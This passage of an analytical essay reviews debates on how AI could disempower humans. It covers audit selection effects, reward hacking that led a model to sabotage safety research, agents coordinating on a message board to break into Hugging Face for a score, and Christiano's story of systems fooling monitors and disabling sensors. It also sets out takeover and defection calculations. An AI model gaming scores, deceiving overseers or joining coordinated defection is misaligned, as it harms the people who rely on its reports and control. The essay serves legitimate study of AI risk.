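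Something similar can happen without retraining. Say a company runs 1,000 systems, of which 950 tamper whenever it brings an immediate benefit, and 50 have long-term goals and behave well for now. In each round, auditors catch and remove half of the remaining tamperers. After five rounds, about 30 tamperers and all 50 systems with long-term goals are left. The share of systems with long-term goals has risen from 5% to about 63%, though their number hasn't changed.

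This leaves out honest systems, which don't tamper and also survive every audit. Adding them to the original 1,000 changes the result a great deal:

| Honest systems added | Long-horizon share at the start | After five rounds | Once no tamperers are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 63% | 100% |
| 50 | 4.8% | 39% | 50% |
| 950 | 2.6% | 4.9% | 5% |

Auditors remove the tamperers but never change the ratio of long-horizon systems to honest ones. If training produces honest systems 19 times as often as long-horizon ones, removing the tamperers leaves the company with 95% honest systems. If training hardly ever produces honest systems, the audits make things look better while the share of dangerous systems grows. So the strength of Christiano's first reply depends on how training generalizes, which he and Ngo could not settle.

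Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the problem Christiano was describing, and that AI systems would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, since a dishonest AI hurts the company that employs it much as a dishonest employee does. Christiano replied that the tampering needn't be well hidden. Companies would notice it, he said, and any problem common enough to hurt profits is also easy to train away on the surface. Edelman's point is strongest where the tampering hurts the employer, as when a company loses customers because its user reports are fake. It is weaker for a police force, which loses little when its software suppresses complaints.

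Christiano's second reply is that, as in Part II, a system that picks up almost any long-term goal partway through training has good reason to score well, in this case because the training program would automatically change the goal if scores were low. This applies even to a system that is worse than people at long-term planning, because it only has to see that it should do well on its current task.

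He gave a 25% chance that this would both become a serious issue soon enough to be relevant and resist simple fixes. That figure excludes a problem that developers could easily fix but didn't. Edelman called the idea speculative but plausible. He thought a system that aimed only to do the task might score better, because training could improve it directly over many episodes, while a system with some other goal has to work out each time that it should do well. He also pointed out that this would have to happen almost every time to refute the essay's main claim. Christiano agreed that the situation is much better if it happens only sometimes. But developers might not be able to tell which systems it had happened to.

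### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested how cheating on short tasks generalizes. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to make a program quit early in a way that the testing software counted as a pass.

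The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations it had not trained on. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training in chat conversations, it behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misbehavior, although the model kept cheating.

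This finding doesn't fit well with Barak and Edelman's expectation that a system trained on short tasks would maximize its training score and do little else, because sabotaging safety research earned the model nothing in training. But MacDiarmid and colleagues didn't show that the model had a goal lasting years, and they had deliberately taught it the cheats and picked tasks that allowed them. The large effect of one sentence permitting the cheating also suggests that what a model learns from cheating depends on more than its scores.

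In a case from July 2026, AI agents seem to have pursued a goal more like the one Christiano expected. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. If so, they attacked a real company for the sake of a score, and their goal may not have extended beyond the end of the evaluation.

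In the 2022 discussion, a commenter asked Barak whether he was forecasting that AI systems in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods. Barak answered that such systems would consist of pieces that each make short-term progress people can understand, as a self-driving car might get from New York to Los Angeles by a series of short trips. The commenter expected systems that were harder to interpret, with mostly short-term goals but at least some long-term ones.

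In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These tasks are far longer than predicting the next word, which supports Uesato's concern about a rising horizon. The estimate doesn't refute Barak, who never denied that AI would work alone for long stretches. It also measures skill rather than goals, and an agent that can finish a four-hour task may have no goals beyond it.

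### Christiano's own estimates

In his 2022 comments on the essay, Christiano agreed that AI systems probably wouldn't take over the world, but put the risk at 10–20%, "depending on what we are measuring", without giving a date. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto, by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The definition doesn't specify how far ahead the systems' goals reach, so it could cover the end of either part of the 2019 essay.

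EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he also estimated the risk of takeover that month, giving a 10% chance over the next year and a chance near 50% over three years if AI labs fail to take proactive steps. The 50% can't be compared directly with his 10–20% from 2022, because the earlier figure had no deadline and the new one assumes that the labs don't act. The change is clearest in the one-year figure, which roughly equals the low end of his 2022 estimate for an unlimited period.

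Christiano told Patel that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

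## Whether many systems can cause a catastrophe that none of them planned

Part I suggests that millions of systems with simple goals could take control of the future away from people, even if training never produces a system with long-term goals. In 2021, Christiano and Ngo used Facebook's news feed, which may make politics more polarized, as a test case for this idea. Ngo thought the feed steers the future in a weak sense, even though it isn't an agent.

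Christiano answered that the feed steers the world toward polarization about as much as a toaster steers it toward more toast. What the feed shows people may polarize politics, but the feed doesn't select posts for that effect. Making it better at selecting posts therefore wouldn't necessarily make politics more polarized.

A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions of a product on different users and keeps the one that scores better, comes closer to steering. Christiano said it would steer toward whatever the company measures if the company scaled the tests up to more users and longer periods, rather than randomizing each user separately. Randomizing users separately misses effects that spread between them. If one version of a feed turns its readers against their neighbors, users of the other version in the same town feel the effects too. A company that gave whole towns different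 versions and compared them a year later could detect such changes and select for them. But ten-year tests run one after another would yield only ten results in a century. Christiano agreed with Ngo that such methods can steer the very long term only if the systems also generalize in some way.

These examples make it harder to interpret the post's phrase "collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Having millions of such systems doesn't by itself create resistance to reform. Systems that optimize only today's score, like Clarke's police AI, gain nothing by resisting a law that takes effect next year. Selection could produce some resistance without foresight, since the software still in use after several reforms would be whatever happened to get around them.

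There are at least four ways that many systems could do harm together, and they require different goals.

| How the harm arises | Example | Does any system need a long-term goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects add up | Many news feeds compete for clicks and politics becomes more polarized | No |
| Competition favors whoever optimizes hardest | Firms hand decisions to AI because slower firms lose business | No |
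| Similar systems defect at the same moment without agreeing to | Many influence-seeking systems treat the same war as their chance | Usually, because they must value what they will hold afterward |
| Systems cooperate deliberately | Agents share information and attack a company together | No, if they share a near-term goal |

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch put competition at the center of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). An agent-agnostic process continues no matter which agents carry out its parts. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Persuading the whole group not to go can even be easier than persuading one person.

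In his main story, competing companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it make deals faster, and the rest fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. Each firm roughly aims to maximize production. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that the firms do any harm, and even their directors can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure of the harm, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't stop them. Production gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

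Critch then varies the details. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones relax theirs or lose importance. The ending stays the same because competitors still gain by removing the slowest step, which is often one done by a person.

War can also cause a catastrophe that no one planned. Critch imagines two countries that each threaten total retaliation if their AI detects an attack. A malfunction then causes a false alarm, which starts a war that kills everyone. The result is the same whether the AI launches the weapons itself or a person launches them because they believe the alarm.

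Critch wanted people to work on the systems' motives as well as on the pressure to compete. He also thought some agent-agnostic processes could protect society, such as a market in which private regulators compete to find better ways to control AI.

### Would firms with aligned AI lose?

In the comments, Christiano asked why the shareholders in this story do so badly. A firm whose AI is aligned with its owners can automate, trade and invest as efficiently as any other. Competition pushes the firm to produce a lot, but the owners can still decide what to do with the proceeds. If oxygen were running out, aligned AI would work as hard to secure it as other systems work to build factories.

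The owners have to spend something on living well, and rivals that spend less will grow faster. Christiano thought this cost was very small. By his rough estimate, if people save 99% of their income on average and one owner saves 95%, that owner's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of $10{,}000^{95/99}$, or about 6,900, and the share falls by only 31%. On either estimate, the owner ends up thousands of times richer.

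Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first, the AI that runs a firm checks in with the board regularly, and the board corrects it. These meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that it will serve the board less well, but the board goes ahead because its rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes they would all slow down, but they never agree to do so.

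Christiano considered this a central example of misalignment because the AI keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants. He thought an aligned system would explain where things were heading and seek human help in avoiding that outcome, though he agreed that alignment doesn't guarantee success at bargaining.

Shulman added that only a few parties would need to reach a bargain. By his 2021 figures, the world produced more than $130 trillion a year, of which the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion. These powers can force companies and small countries to comply. Leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk.

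One commenter described a catastrophe that could happen without bad motives, in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to serve them but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats that a crisis then sets off. These systems could count as intent aligned, since their motives are good. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that couldn't foresee the danger.

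Another commenter questioned whether firms serve their owners even now, since firms try to raise the value of their shares and can do that by poisoning the town where their shareholders live. Christiano's objection also doesn't cover people who own no shares, who could lose influence even if firms served their owners perfectly.

### Christiano's version of the story

Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021, soon after Critch's essay. In the story, AI systems run factories, manage investments and design drones, and at first people understand what they are doing. Then the work becomes too complicated to evaluate directly, so people judge it by results.

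In the scenario's early failures, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city while ensuring that reports from it still look good. People respond by penalizing fraud they discover later and adding more cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year, and for a long time people are safer and richer. But AI builds and runs each new layer of monitoring, which is harder to understand than the last. Eventually machines disable the sensors, seize data centers and stop or kill people who try to intervene, while every report still shows that all is well.

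Christiano said that every machine in this story is misaligned, because each one pursues results that people will rate highly in hindsight, whether or not people get what they want. The harm comes from this misalignment rather than from helpful systems getting in one another's way. It also requires the systems' goals to extend further and further into the future, since the penalties for fraud arrive later and later. Christiano thought alignment would probably be easier than in the story, and that it was rather unlikely that all the systems would generalize so neatly from their training.

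Rohin Shah thought both stories combined poor coordination with misaligned systems, and that fixing either problem would make the stories much less plausible. Critch agreed, but he and Christiano disagreed about which problem is harder to avoid. Critch expected companies and countries to accept poorly aligned systems because they couldn't agree to wait. Christiano thought that preserving human values would require giving up very little unless aligning individual systems proved hard. Critch gave at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

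Critch's production web story explains how misaligned firms could spread without any of them planning for the next decade, if customers and investors keep choosing whichever firm did best last quarter. It doesn't show that aligned firms would destroy their owners. Critch describes the firms' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business practices, which is already a form of misalignment.

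### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest later version of this argument is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud. According to the summary in *Human empowerment in an AI society*, they argue that people can lose control without any rogue superintelligence, because the economy, the state and culture come to rely less on human participation.

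*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a version for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes the influence people have through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the influence they have because society needs them. For example, a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore its citizens entirely. If AI does most of the work and fighting, the government has much less reason to listen to them, even if elections continue. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people in another. Citizens without incomes, for instance, have less money to spend on politics.

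*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* treats the paper by Kulveit and his coauthors as further support for Christiano's "whimper", but the two start from different premises. Christiano described what might happen if people fail to solve intent alignment. Kulveit and his coauthors argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Proxies also matter less in their account, since a company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI may be measuring its costs accurately.

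*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025) objects that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or leave some people in power. Humans would no longer earn wages, but some would still own capital. If AI systems earned wages instead, governments could tax them. AI might produce most films and books, but people with money would still decide which ones to buy. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies also seem unlikely to compete until they too lose power, especially if truthful AI advisers are warning them. The essay's rough guess is that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

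This is a good reply to the claim that *everyone* would lose control, but most people could still lose their influence for good, even if no AI system had a long-term goal. The essay accepts that only a small fraction of humans might own significant capital and that states could stop serving citizens whose labor they don't need. The people who remained in charge might have long-term goals, but they wouldn't need to have planned this outcome.

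The essay also describes a stronger case, in which AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and compares it to Part I. About 20 leading developers and hundreds of smaller companies compete for customers, many of whom prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People come to think it's fine for AI to spend resources on its own pursuits, and those who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority.

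AI probably wouldn't stay in this halfway state for long. Developers would have millions of fast AI researchers working on alignment, and these might solve the problem if they were aligned enough to help. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, which would bring back the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

### Would influence-seeking systems police one another?

Part II ends in a correlated automation failure, in which many influence-seeking systems turn on people at about the same time. Ngo questioned why they would, since the systems with the most influence have the most to lose from a collapse and so have reason to police one another and strengthen society's safeguards. He compared them to world leaders. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that is unlikely unless they can coordinate and make commitments that still bind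 them afterward.

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, thought such a failure could happen without especially strong coordination. During China's Warlord Era, in the early twentieth century, many military commanders made themselves warlords. In his view, the main reason today's leaders don't all launch coups is that they see nothing to gain. An influence-seeking system might have much to gain, because it could seize human property during a collapse, or people might give it more power to deal with the emergency. If it waited, people might organize to take back the influence it already had.

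A simple example shows how both of them could be right. Suppose a system values its current influence at 10. If enough systems defect, the defectors end up with 30 and the loyal systems get nothing. If too few defect, the defectors lose everything and the loyal systems keep their 10. Defecting then has a higher expected value than staying loyal if the chance that enough others will join is above 25%. For a system that starts with 20, the chance has to be above 40%. Having more to lose makes a system more cautious, as Ngo argued. But a war that every system can observe might raise all their estimates of that chance past the threshold at once, even if they exchange no messages. Near-identical copies could coordinate this way more easily, since each could expect the others to reason as it does.

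Ngo replied that the key question was whether some group of systems could cause and benefit from a catastrophe while others opposed them. He thought this would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. Dai asked whether systems would eventually reach that level if alignment remained unsolved. Ngo said they probably would, but he was very unsure, partly because the answer depended on whether attack is easier than defense and how many powerful systems are mostly aligned. Dai also pointed out that the systems might leave people alone because they expected to control most of the universe anyway, which he considered almost as bad. Ngo said he mostly doubted that things would go wrong in this particular way.

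A system that behaves well for years while waiting for a crisis must have a long-term goal. But many systems can act at the same time without having long-term goals. In a bank run, depositors who only want their money this week can ruin a bank without agreeing to act together.

### Agents that worked together for a score

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents can also cooperate on purpose. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

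The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how they were scored, so a joint attack doesn't appear to require a long-term goal. Ngo had thought that simultaneous defection would require strong ways to coordinate and commit, and a message board gave these agents at least a way to coordinate. Agents that stayed out confirm his prediction about policing only if they tried to stop the attack.

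The agents communicated and worked together, so the break-in isn't an example of systems pursuing separate proxies and together causing harm that none of them planned. It is also weak evidence about whether agents would stay united once their interests conflicted. All of them could use the same information about scoring, and they lost little by sharing it. Influence after a collapse would be harder to share, since two systems can't both have the final say over the same army.
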